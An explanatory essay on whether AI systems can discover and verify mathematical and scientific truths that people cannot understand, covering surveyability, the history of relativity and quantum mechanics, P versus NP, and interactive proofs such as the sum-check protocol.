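# Can AI find and confirm truths that the smartest people cannot understand?

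## What does it mean for a truth to be beyond human understanding?

AI systems now write mathematical proofs and propose scientific findings faster than people can read them. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gave the example of a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, which already held dozens of proofs written by AI. Many were probably correct, but there were a substantial number that no expert had volunteered to check, and several of the people who submitted these admitted that they were not qualified to check them. Tao thought that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understands well enough to explain.

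People call a result "beyond human understanding" when nobody would have thought of it, when it is too long to read, or when it might be impossible for any person to grasp. Some of the disagreement about whether machines can find such truths, and how anyone could know they are correct, comes from using the same phrase for these different situations. Philosophers were already arguing about a version of this question in the 1970s, after a computer carried out part of a proof that no mathematician could check by hand.

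### True, found, verified, understood

The product of 48,271 and 90,533 is 4,370,118,443, and this was true before anyone multiplied the two numbers. Someone who types them into a calculator has found the product, and someone who repeats the calculation on a second machine or on paper has verified it. Understanding requires more, because a seven-year-old can do both with two calculators and have no idea why the answer is right. An adult who knows how long multiplication works can explain why the method gives the right answer and use it on other numbers.

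For any claim, we can ask whether it is true and whether anyone has found it, verified it or understood it. Verifying a claim means establishing that it is correct, with or without seeing why. Understanding it means seeing why it is true well enough to explain it, adapt it and use its ideas elsewhere. Most true equations between long numbers have never been written down, so nobody has found them. The unread proofs on the Erdős site, if they are correct, contain answers that a person or an AI has found but nobody has verified.

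People very often know that a claim is correct without understanding it. Suppose a number theorist tells a friend that every positive whole number is the sum of at most four square numbers. The friend can try a few cases (7 is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1, and 23 is 9 + 9 + 4 + 1), but these do not establish the theorem, so the friend relies mostly on the expert's word. That word is good evidence, since mathematicians proved the theorem long ago. The friend now knows that the theorem is true but cannot explain why.

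Many philosophers distinguish knowledge from understanding, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) explains. Knowledge is easy to pass on. Anyone who hears from a reliable source that the next train arrives at 4:15 knows it. Understanding is harder to pass on, on one account because it is a skill. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how changing one part will affect the others, and nobody learns to do that just by being told a fact. The philosopher Stephen Grimm objects that understanding can be easy to pass on. When someone arrives late for a meeting and says "traffic", the listener understands at once because they already have the right background. If Grimm is right, much of what looks like inability to understand is missing background, which people can acquire, as the number theorist's friend could by taking a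 course.

What a person can do with an idea is a better test of understanding than whether they feel they understand it. People often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but the psychologist Frank Keil has argued that they are often badly wrong.

Understanding can also come before verification. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, discuss a short argument that there is no largest prime number (a prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide). Suppose that N is the largest prime. Multiply together all the whole numbers up to N, add one, and call the result M. No number from 2 to N divides M. The argument concludes that M is a prime larger than N, which is a contradiction. The error is easy to miss, but M need not be prime just because nothing from 2 to N divides it. If N is 5, then M is 121,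 which is 11 times 11. The correct argument needs only that M has some prime factor, which must be larger than N. A reader could still get a decent grasp of why the primes never run out from the faulty version, even though it would fail a check.

In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) divide verification into three questions: whether each step of the proof follows, whether the statement at the end means what people intended, and whether the result matters. A computer can settle whether the steps follow, but they argue that only a reader who knows the subject can judge what the statement means. For example, DeDeo and Duede recall an early attempt to prove a classical law about primes inside a computer system, where a faulty definition of "prime" meant that there were no primes. The proof went through but established nothing of interest, since any claim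 holds for every member of an empty collection.

In a 1999 essay, Yehuda Rav imagined verification without understanding: a mathematician types a precise question into a device called PYTHIAGORA and learns whether the statement is true. The logician Ali Enayat (2026) revives this thought experiment in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*. Rav knew, as logicians do, that no such universal device can exist, but he argued that it would be a disaster for mathematics because new methods and concepts come out of the search for proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, agree with Rav and quote the mathematician William Thurston on people who print out the first 10,000 primes and then discover that a list of answers was not what they wanted.

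For most of history, people had little practical reason to distinguish verifying a result from understanding it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) argues that as long as people had to read a proof to confirm it, they came to understand it along the way. A program can check a proof without anyone understanding it. People may not notice this loss of understanding until something fails, and *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) describes what is then at stake as "the difference between a diagnosis and a mystery".

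### Informal proof, formal proof and surveyability

Proofs in journals and textbooks are informal proofs. They mix ordinary language with symbols and leave many steps for the reader to fill in. Mathematicians check them through discussion and peer review, but mistakes still get through. John Harrison's 2008 article *Formal Proof* mentions a book from the 1930s that took 130 pages to list the errors of major mathematicians up to 1900. Experts also have no sharp line between a gap in an informal proof and a step that the author reasonably left out. They rely on a rough consensus that changes over time.

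A formal proof spells out every step in a logical language with fixed rules, so that a program can check it. Writing one by hand is so laborious that few people wanted to do it. Bertrand Russell reported that his intellect "never quite recovered from the strain" of *Principia Mathematica*, an early attempt. Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, made the work bearable by mechanically accepting or rejecting each step. Formal proofs are still long. DeDeo and Duede compare two versions of the proof of a recent theorem in combinatorics. The informal version has about 13,000 words and seventeen labelled statements, and the Lean version has at least 910 declarations. Many philosophers and mathematicians hold that an informal proof is correct only if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson call this the Standard View and think it is backwards,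 because logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already accepted. They grant that mathematicians can generally formalize a correct informal proof, so the disagreement is mostly about where a proof's value comes from.

A proof is surveyable if a single competent person can read and check all of it. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko made the term prominent in 1979, when he wrote about the theorem that four colours are enough for any map. Its proof included more than a thousand cases that only a computer could practically work through. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, object that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes for taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes for going through it step by step. They prefer a later distinction by the philosopher Bassler, in which a proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and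 globally surveyable if a person can grasp why those steps are enough to prove the theorem. Ludwig Wittgenstein had made surveyability a central concern decades before Tymoczko. On Enayat's reading, he did not require a proof to be short or easy, only that people could reproduce it and recognize it as the same proof. Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko that a good mathematician's proof does not become a new sort of proof because a student cannot follow it, and that the same goes for a computer's proof that mathematicians cannot follow. That seems right, and it means that "unsurveyable" describes a relation between a proof and its readers.

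### Four grades

With these terms it is possible to be more exact about "beyond human understanding", which can mean any of the following, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. People could not have found the result, but they follow it once someone shows it to them.
2. The argument is too long for one person to read.
3. Someone understands each part, but nobody understands the whole.
4. The result needs concepts that no human can form.

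Samuel Arbesman illustrated grade 1 in a 2013 essay for Slate. Suppose one paper shows that A implies B, another in a distant field shows that B implies C, and nobody has read both. A program with access to both papers reports that A implies C, and any expert who reads the report understands it immediately. If experts can explain a result in their own words and use it, that is evidence that it is no harder to understand than this. It is harder to show that people *could not* have found it. Decades of failed attempts suggest they couldn't, but perhaps few people tried, or they all tried the same thing.

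A result belongs in grade 2 (excessive length) if its proof is too long for one lifetime and there is no readable version. In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025) put a generous reading pace at about a thousand basic logical steps an hour, so a formal proof of a billion steps would take a million hours, or about five hundred years of full-time work. But the number of formal steps is a bad measure of how much a person would have to read. In Yu and Jia's own example, a theorem about the densest way to stack spheres, an argument of a few hundred printed pages grew to roughly half a million lines of code and hundreds of millions of steps.

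Yu and Jia suspect that machine proofs often have no readable version. Older proofs of great length were organized into lemmas and key ideas that a specialist could summarize, whereas machine proofs can have almost no such structure. They also cite results in logic showing that, within a given system of axioms, some true statements have proofs that cannot be made substantially shorter. These results are solid, but they don't establish that any particular machine proof is of this kind. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation for the lack of structure: training rewards a prover for passing the proof checker and does not favour readable proofs over unreadable ones. If so, a shorter proof might exist that no system was trained to look for.

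In grade 3, somebody can understand each part of the proof, but nobody understands how the parts fit together. For example, a theorem might rest on one result from geometry, one from number theory and one from a large computation, with a different specialist vouching for each and taking the other two on trust. To show that a real theorem was like this, one would have to find specialists who could explain each part, and fail to find anyone who could explain why the parts together suffice. In Bassler's terms, the proof is locally surveyable by a group but globally surveyable by no one. This need not be permanent, since one of the specialists could spend five years learning the other two fields. It can also get worse if a specialist retires and nobody else has learned that part.

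The idea behind grade 4 is that some truths need concepts that humans could not learn through any amount of study. Philosophers call this limit cognitive closure. In *The Legibility Problem*, a 2026 essay, the computational biologist Matthew Carter expects that AI systems may state their findings in concepts that do not map onto human ones, though Carter also treats legibility as a matter of degree. Yu and Jia allow that mathematics might divide into a part people can understand and a part they cannot.

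Evidence for this is much harder to find. If nobody understands a result today, that may be only because it is very long or because no expert has bothered to read it. In a Slate essay, Arbesman asked whether the limits on understanding might be theoretical as well as practical. He pointed to equations that a pattern-finding program had produced and no one really understood, and to computer proofs that no single person had taken in. Neither example shows more than a practical limit. More persuasive evidence would be a long record of capable people, with plenty of time and the best available explanations, making no headway with a concept that a machine goes on using successfully. Even then, someone might later find a better explanation.

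Only this last grade is a limit in principle, because more time would not help someone whose mind cannot form the concept. A person with unlimited time and memory could read the billion steps or learn all three fields, and could eventually find the link between A and C.

A formal proof uses only a fixed set of rules, all of which a person can learn, so the same tireless reader could follow any formal proof line by line, even one from a mind with wholly alien concepts. A theorem with a formal proof can therefore be beyond human concepts only in the sense that this reader would agree with every step and still not see why the theorem is true. Arguments for claims about the physical world have no such fixed set of rules, so the reader might be unable to follow even the individual steps.

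## Did only a few people ever understand relativity, quantum mechanics and P versus NP?

Relativity, quantum mechanics and P versus NP are difficult in three quite different ways, and the story that only twelve people understood relativity is mostly wrong. These examples matter here because nobody can point to a truth that needs concepts no human can form, so people may argue from ideas that seem to come close. If only twelve people can understand a theory, perhaps there is another that nobody can. Relativity and quantum mechanics both have a reputation for being understood by very few people. Nobody has managed to settle P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science.

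### Relativity

General relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915, explains gravity as the curving of space and time. It predicts that starlight passing close to the Sun bends by about 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), twice the 0.87 that Newton's theory gives. British astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919 and concluded that the result supported Einstein's prediction. The New York Times' *Lights All Askew in the Heavens* (1919) reported the news on 10 November. One of its headlines was "A Book for 12 Wise Men". According to the headline, Einstein had told his publishers that no more than 12 people in the world could understand the book.

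Whatever Einstein told the publishers, the number was too low. In 1917 he had published a short book explaining the theory to readers without advanced mathematics. That summer the mathematician Hermann Weyl lectured on the theory to students in Zurich, and the lectures became a textbook in 1918. At least thirteen people alive in November 1919 had published technical work on the theory or its mathematics: Einstein, Weyl, Hilbert, Klein, Noether, Lorentz, de Sitter, Droste, Levi-Civita, Nordström, Thirring, Reissner and Eddington. That count excludes the students and anyone who had read the papers but published nothing.

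The number is even smaller in the other famous story. The astronomer Arthur Eddington, who helped lead the eclipse expeditions, later told it to the physicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar. *Only Three People Understand General Relativity*, a forum thread, quotes Chandrasekhar's version. At the end of the London meeting that announced the eclipse results, Ludwik Silberstein told Eddington that he must be one of three people in the world who understood general relativity. Eddington demurred, Silberstein told him not to be modest, and Eddington replied, "I am trying to think who the third person is!"

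This is a joke that one of the two men remembered, and nobody at the meeting counted who understood the theory. Silberstein had written an early book on relativity and presumably counted himself as the third. He was also a critic who, according to the editors of the Einstein Papers, argued that something other than gravity might have shifted the stars. At the same meeting J.J. Thomson, the president of the Royal Society, confessed that no one had yet managed to state Einstein's theory in clear language. His remark is better evidence than the joke, because it suggests that many leading British physicists really did not understand the theory.

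Eddington's colleagues had ordinary reasons to be puzzled by general relativity in 1919. The theory was four years old, used a geometry of curved spaces that few physicists had studied, and had come out in German in the middle of a war. According to the history website Quakers in the World, Eddington was the first in Britain to receive papers on the theory, from the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter, who had met Einstein in neutral Holland. Eddington then wrote the first account in English. Some of his colleagues were also hostile. The Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann told Einstein in a letter of November 1919 about resistance from several leading British scientists, according to the editors' notes to *What Is the Theory of Relativity?* in the Einstein Papers.

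For several decades afterwards, few physicists worked on general relativity, largely because there was little to measure. Interest returned in the 1950s and 1960s, and teaching improved with it. Physics students now usually meet special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of motion at high speed, in their first or second year, and many universities offer general relativity to undergraduates. In James Hartle's 2003 textbook, students work out the orbits of planets and light rays around a star before they see the full equations. They can then derive the formula for the bending of starlight, a calculation that was at the forefront of physics in 1915. The angle is four times the Sun's mass, expressed as a length of 1.48 kilometres, divided by the Sun's radius of 696,000 kilometres. This gives 0.0000085 radians, or 1.75 arcseconds.

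### Quantum mechanics

In a 1964 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman said, "I think I can safely say that nobody understands quantum mechanics." The line is usually quoted alone, but Goodreads' *The Character of Physical Law Quotes* includes the passage around it. Feynman had just rejected the story that only twelve people understood relativity. He said there might have been a time when only one man did, before he wrote his paper, but afterwards a lot of people did, "certainly more than twelve". He contrasted this with quantum mechanics, which he asked the audience not to try to understand "in terms of some model". He also asked them to stop asking "But how can it be like that?", since nobody knew.

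So Feynman was talking about a picture of what is going on. He did not mean that physicists could not use the theory, and he himself shared a Nobel Prize for work on the quantum theory of light and electrons. In a later lecture, excerpted in the University of St Andrews' *Quotations*, he introduced material that physics students learn in the third or fourth year of graduate school and said that they didn't understand it either.

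The double-slit experiment shows the difference. A physicist fires electrons one at a time at a barrier with two narrow slits. Each electron lands at a single spot on a screen behind it, but after thousands of electrons the spots form stripes, separated by bands where almost none land. To predict the stripes, a student assigns a number called an amplitude to each route, adds the two amplitudes and squares the result. (Amplitudes are generally complex numbers, but ordinary ones are enough to show the idea.) Suppose both amplitudes are 0.1 at one point on the screen. Their sum is 0.2, so the probability of landing there is 0.04, twice the 0.02 we would get by squaring each amplitude first and then adding. Where the amplitudes are 0.1 and −0.1, the sum is zero and no electrons arrive, even though some would arrive if either slit were closed.

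Undergraduates learn to do this calculation correctly, but physicists disagree about which slit the electron went through. Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, reported on a survey by the journal Nature, which contacted over 15,000 researchers and heard back from more than 1,100. According to The Quantum Insider's *A Century Into Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can’t Agree What It Means* (2025), 31% answered that an unobserved electron goes through both slits and 14% that it goes through only one. Nearly half thought the question was meaningless.

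They were just as divided over the theory as a whole. The Copenhagen interpretation, which makes measurement central and discourages questions about what a particle is doing between measurements, was the most popular choice, at 36%. Another 17% preferred interpretations in which the quantum state describes what an observer knows, and 15% chose many-worlds, in which every possible outcome happens in its own branch of the universe. Only 24% were confident that their choice was correct.

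About 7% of the people Nature contacted replied, and those who care about interpretation were probably more likely to, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the disagreement is real, and it also appears in an earlier, smaller poll described in Science News' *Poll of quantum physicists shows agreement, disagreement and something in between*, in which 42% chose Copenhagen and 18% many-worlds. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) notes that views in the 2025 survey were diverse at every career stage, so the disagreement will not end as one generation retires.

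More expertise does not bring agreement on the favourite interpretation either. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that almost half of the experimental physicists chose Copenhagen, compared with only a third of the theorists and 20% of researchers who specialize in the foundations or philosophy of the theory. The physicist Carlo Rovelli thinks many physicists stay with Copenhagen because it works well enough, according to The Quantum Insider.

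If understanding a theory means being able to explain it, adapt it and use it elsewhere, physicists do the last two very well with quantum mechanics, which they use to design lasers and computer chips. Whether anyone can explain it depends on which view of the theory is right. If many-worlds is correct, Feynman was wrong when he spoke, because Hugh Everett had published the idea in 1957 and some physicists already understood what the theory describes. If the half who call the double-slit question meaningless are correct, there was never a further fact about the slits to understand. Feynman's remark is literally right only if the true account is one that nobody has thought of, and someone might still think of it.

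### P versus NP

The P versus NP question is easy to understand, but nobody has answered it. It asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists think not, which they write as P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asks the reader to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can check a proposed list almost at once, because there are only 44,850 pairs to look up, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying all the groups. A fast method for any one of tens of thousands of problems, including planning the shortest tour through a list of cities, would give fast methods for all of them.

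Kurt Gödel raised a version of the P versus NP question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, and Stephen Cook gave it its modern form in 1971. Unlike general relativity in 1919, it has received plenty of attention. The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept a web page of claimed solutions, and *Our thoughts on pnp* (2020) counts 116 of them by September 2016. Of these, 62 were for P = NP and 49 for P ≠ NP, so at least 49 were wrong whichever answer is correct. The field accepted none of the 116.

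William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled researchers about P versus NP three times. For the first poll, reported in Gasarch (2002), he posted to newsgroups and emailed every theorist whose address he had, and 100 people answered. Of the 79 who gave a date, 17 expected a solution before 2020. *Guess Which Way?* (2024) lists the share who believed that P ≠ NP as 61% in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Among experts in 2019 it was 99%, though none of them could prove it. Gasarch's own announcement, Computational Complexity's *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now* (2019), gives the overall share for 2019 as "about 80%", so opinion may not have moved after 2012. The samples were self-selected and had 100 to 152 people, so differences of a few points mean little.

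A proof of P ≠ NP would have to rule out every possible fast method, including ones nobody has imagined. Researchers have also shown, in three well-known barrier results, that several obvious strategies must fail. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, describes such results as having the form "technique X will not suffice to prove Y".

- **Relativization (1975).** Imagine giving every computer an oracle, a box that answers one kind of question in a single step. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed an oracle that makes P equal NP, and another that makes them differ. Many older proof methods work equally well whether or not the computers have an oracle. If such a method proved P ≠ NP, it would also prove it for computers whose oracle makes the two equal, which is impossible.
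- **Natural proofs (1994).** To show that a function is hard to compute, researchers often looked for a property that most functions have, that is fairly easy to test for, and that no easily computed function has. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that such a test would also tell truly random data from the output of a pseudorandom generator, a quick program whose output is supposed to look random. Much of cryptography assumes that nobody can do this efficiently. If the assumption is right, no such property exists for the general problem. So the hardness that people hoped to prove gets in the way of this method of proving it.
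- **Algebrization (2008).** In the 1990s researchers got around relativization by turning logical formulas into polynomials. Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this wider set of methods cannot settle the question either.

Researchers learn from the barriers which approaches to give up on. The barriers do not show that P ≠ NP is unprovable, or that a proof would be hard to follow.

As of early December 2026, P versus NP is still open, although a related problem was solved in November. For a two-by-two table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both are also defined for larger tables. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparably fast method exists for the permanent. This conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. On 23 November Anthropic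 and OpenAI each released an AI proof of it. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains Anthropic's result that, for the permanent of a table with n rows, the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3), for some positive constant c. This grows faster than any fixed power of n, since n^k is only 2 to the power k log n.

Both proofs end with diagonalization, the old technique of building a problem on which every candidate method gets at least one answer wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks diagonalization should let them avoid the natural proofs barrier. But Fortnow points out that circuits that can only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary computers, so the result does not carry over to P versus NP.

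Fortnow and Aaronson disagree about how close a proof is. Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine", and compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, felt "for the first time ever, that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". He had been most shaken by an AI proof, released the day after the ones about the permanent, that large matrices cannot be multiplied faster than a certain speed. He had never expected that to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

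Fortnow is right that there is no known way to attack the problem, but that seems a weak basis for a forecast of several decades. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) mentions that many computer scientists had also thought VP ≠ VNP was well out of reach. One reader of Fortnow's post brought up Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. Proving it meant ruling out every possible arrangement, which must once have looked just as hopeless, but mathematicians eventually did it. Aaronson offers only a feeling and does not give a date.

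An undergraduate can understand the P versus NP question in an afternoon, though nobody has solved it. When a proof arrives, it might be five pages or five million lines long, and we can't tell which from how long the problem has been open.

### From few to none

If only a few people can understand some truths, there may be others that nobody will ever understand. The argument for this starts from the fact that people differ in ability. Some students never manage calculus despite good teaching and honest effort, and some who do manage it get stuck in later courses. If there is a most capable person, and truths come in every degree of difficulty, then some truths are too difficult even for that person. Training also takes longer as a field builds on its earlier results, while careers stay about the same length.

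Even experts do not fully understand some results in their own fields. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding the proofs of several famous theorems in complexity theory, even after hearing the authors give talks on them. One was the original proof of the PCP theorem, which is about proofs that a reader can check by looking at only a few places. Other papers relied on mathematics from neighbouring subfields, which he had to accept. If a leading specialist takes some results in his own field on trust, it is not absurd to think that some results might be too hard for anyone to understand.

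A truth can become easier to understand, which the argument overlooks. Human brains have not improved since 1919, but far more people can now derive the bending of starlight because teachers have found a shorter way to do it. As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow checked every step of the proof of a new theorem called the switching lemma, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing." He only really understood it years later, after he and Sophie Laplante had written a different proof. Irit Dinur likewise found a simpler proof of the PCP theorem. So when an expert fails to understand a theorem, the obstacle may be the particular proof they read.

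The fact that few people understand a theory is also poor evidence that few could. Suppose one adult in a thousand could learn a theory in three years of full-time study. In a country with 40 million adults, that is 40,000 people. If only 200 of them ever start, and half of those give up because of money or boredom, 100 people understand the theory, though 40,000 could. General relativity was in this position for decades. The interpretation of quantum mechanics may partly be in the same position now, since many physicists are content that the theory works.

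These replies weaken the inference but don't refute its conclusion. People found shorter routes to relativity and the switching lemma, but that doesn't show that every truth has one. Quantum mechanics is the hardest of the three cases for an optimist, because very capable people have argued about its meaning for a century, with excellent teaching and many experiments, and they are not converging. But they do have several accounts that people can state, teach and compare, which we would not expect if the human mind could not form the concepts at all.

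The examples are also biased, because until computers began to produce results of their own, an idea could enter the record only if some person had at least roughly grasped it. Einstein understood general relativity before anyone else heard of it, and whoever first asks a question like P versus NP has to understand the question. The history of human ideas would therefore contain no truths that no human could grasp, whether or not such truths exist.

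## Why can an answer be checked without being understood?

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it, and often a different kind of work. For example, someone factoring 8051 by hand can try dividing it by each prime in turn, and the first that divides it exactly is the 23rd prime, 83. But anyone told that 8051 is 83 times 97 can confirm it with one multiplication.

The factors do not show how anyone found them. One person may have done all 23 divisions. Another may have noticed that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). A third may have guessed. All three give the same two numbers, and the same multiplication confirms them.

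### Certificates

In computer science, a certificate is extra information that makes an answer quick to check. For example, 83 is a certificate that 8051 is not prime, because it divides 8051 exactly. A check is quick if it runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A method that takes n³ steps on an input of n symbols takes a million steps when n is 100, while one that takes 2^n steps takes about 10^30, which is too many to be practical.

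P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of questions for which a program can check a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right certificate. If the true answer is "no", no certificate will pass the check. Every question in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same.

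In November 2026 Aaronson put his confidence that P and NP are different at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow the search for easily checked answers must be, then raised it a point after VP ≠ VNP was proved. But the formal definitions don't exactly match what is practical. Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that P could equal NP through a method too slow for anyone to use, or differ from NP while existing programs handle the cases people care about.

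Mathematical proof fits the same pattern. If the question is whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a million steps, the proof itself is a certificate, because a program can check each step. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that if P equalled NP, a computer could therefore efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, including P versus NP. Fortnow and others joked that a proof of P = NP would earn all seven million, because its discoverer could use it to solve the other six.

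The definition of NP requires certificates only for "yes" answers. In the Facebook example, a list of 300 mutual friends is a certificate for "yes". But if no such group exists, nobody knows of a short list of facts that would always prove it.

### Asking questions at random

A checker who can ask questions is able to confirm more than one who only reads. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, defined a kind of proof that takes the form of a conversation. The prover may have unlimited computing power. The verifier has only polynomial time, but can toss coins and use the results to choose questions. For the conversation to count as an interactive proof, two things must hold:

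- **Completeness.** If the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with very high probability.
- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, no prover, however powerful and whatever its strategy, has more than a tiny chance of convincing the verifier.

The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover or know how it works. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, it is enough for the verifier to trust that its own coin tosses are random.

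The best-known example concerns graphs. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs have the same structure if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines meeting at every point. They still differ in structure, because the hexagon is connected and no line joins the two triangles. In graphs with thousands of points, the difference may be very hard to find. When Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson published the following test in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* in 1991, nobody knew of a short certificate that would always show that two graphs differ in structure.

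The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, renames its points at random and sends the result to the prover. The prover has to say which graph it came from. If the graphs have different structures, a powerful enough prover can compare the shuffled copy with both and always answer correctly. If they have the same structure, the copy is equally likely to have come from either one, and no amount of computing power helps. The prover can only guess, and is right half the time.

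A cheating prover therefore survives one round with probability 1/2, two rounds with probability 1/4, and 20 rounds with probability 1/2^20, or about one in a million. Another 20 rounds would make this about one in a trillion. By then the verifier can be practically sure that the graphs differ but may have no idea how. The prover gives them only a list of answers, such as "first, second, second, first". In the small example, they couldn't tell from this list that one graph is in two pieces.

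The coin tosses are essential because if the verifier's questions were predictable, the prover could write out the whole conversation in advance as a certificate, and the verifier could confirm nothing outside NP. In this test the coin must also stay hidden until the prover has answered, but not every interactive proof needs this secrecy. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that any claim with an interactive proof also has one in which the prover sees every coin toss as it happens.

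### The sum-check protocol

The graph test works for only one type of question, but the sum-check protocol is much more general. It lets a verifier confirm the sum of an enormous number of terms without adding them up. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) explain the protocol in detail.

A small example has only four terms. Let g(x, y) = 2xy + x + y, and suppose that the verifier wants the sum of g over all the ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. The four values are g(0,0) = 0, g(0,1) = 1, g(1,0) = 1 and g(1,1) = 4. An honest prover proceeds as follows:

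1. The prover claims that the sum is 6.
2. The prover adds up over y alone and leaves x as an unknown X. Since g(X,0) = X and g(X,1) = 3X + 1, the first message is 4X + 1.
3. The verifier puts in X = 0 and X = 1, gets 1 + 5 = 6, and sees that this matches the claim. The verifier then picks a random challenge, 3, and works out that 4 × 3 + 1 = 13.
4. The prover now has to justify the 13. With x fixed at 3, g(3,Y) = 6Y + 3 + Y, so the second message is 7Y + 3.
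5. The verifier puts in Y = 0 and Y = 1, gets 3 + 10 = 13, and sees that this matches too. The second random challenge is 2, which gives 7 × 2 + 3 = 17.
6. The verifier calculates g(3,2) directly. It is 12 + 3 + 2 = 17, so the verifier accepts.

The verifier has worked out only one value of g, which was not among the four in the sum. The protocol works because a prover who claims a false total must send a false formula, which gives the wrong value at almost every point.

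Suppose the prover claims a total of 11. The true first message, 4X + 1, would fail the first check, so the prover sends something else that adds up to 11, such as 3X + 4 (4 + 7 = 11). Two different straight lines cross at most once, and the graphs of these two formulas cross at X = 3. If the verifier chooses 3, both formulas give 13, and the prover can be honest from then on and get away with the lie. With any other challenge, the prover must defend a new false number. If the challenge is 5, the false formula gives 19 and the true one gives 21. The prover must then send a second message that adds up to 19, say 9Y + 5. If the second challenge is 2, this gives 23. But g(5,2) is 20 + 5 + 2 = 27, so the verifier rejects the claim.

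Real protocols do this arithmetic in a large finite field. The two sides agree on a large prime p, and after every operation they keep only the remainder after dividing by p, which is a number from 0 to p − 1. This keeps the numbers from growing and lets the verifier choose a challenge with every number equally likely, which is impossible with infinitely many whole numbers. They need a prime because otherwise two different lines can meet many times. With remainders after dividing by 8, for example, the lines y = 4X and y = 0 meet at every even X.

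The field has to be large so that a cheating prover is unlikely to get a lucky challenge. According to MIT, a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most md/|F|, where m is the number of variables, d is the highest power of any one variable, and |F| is how many numbers the field contains. In g, both variables appear only to the first power, so the bound is 2/|F|. In a field of seven numbers that is 2/7, which is too high to be useful. In an example from the lecture notes that uses such a field, the prover sends 4Y instead of the true Y + 5. The verifier picks 3 and catches the lie, because the first formula gives 5 and the second gives 1. If the verifier had picked 4, both would have given 2 and the lie would have passed. With a prime of 128 binary digits, the bound for g is less than one in 10^37.

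Adding up four terms directly is easier than using the protocol. But with 30 variables there are more than a billion terms, and the verifier only has to read 30 short messages and compute one value of the polynomial. The prover still has to compute the whole sum.

Large sums matter because they can encode logic. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, which is 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. Adding it up over zeros and ones gives 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the number of ways to make "x or y" true. The same translation works for much longer formulas, including one that describes a group of 300 mutual friends. If a prover shows that the total for this formula is 0, no such group exists, and the verifier has confirmed a "no" for which nobody has a short certificate. (The prime has to be larger than the biggest possible total, since in a field of seven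 numbers a total of 7 would look like 0.)

### How much a limited checker can confirm

In 1990, Adi Shamir used the sum-check protocol to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions for which a "yes" answer has an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

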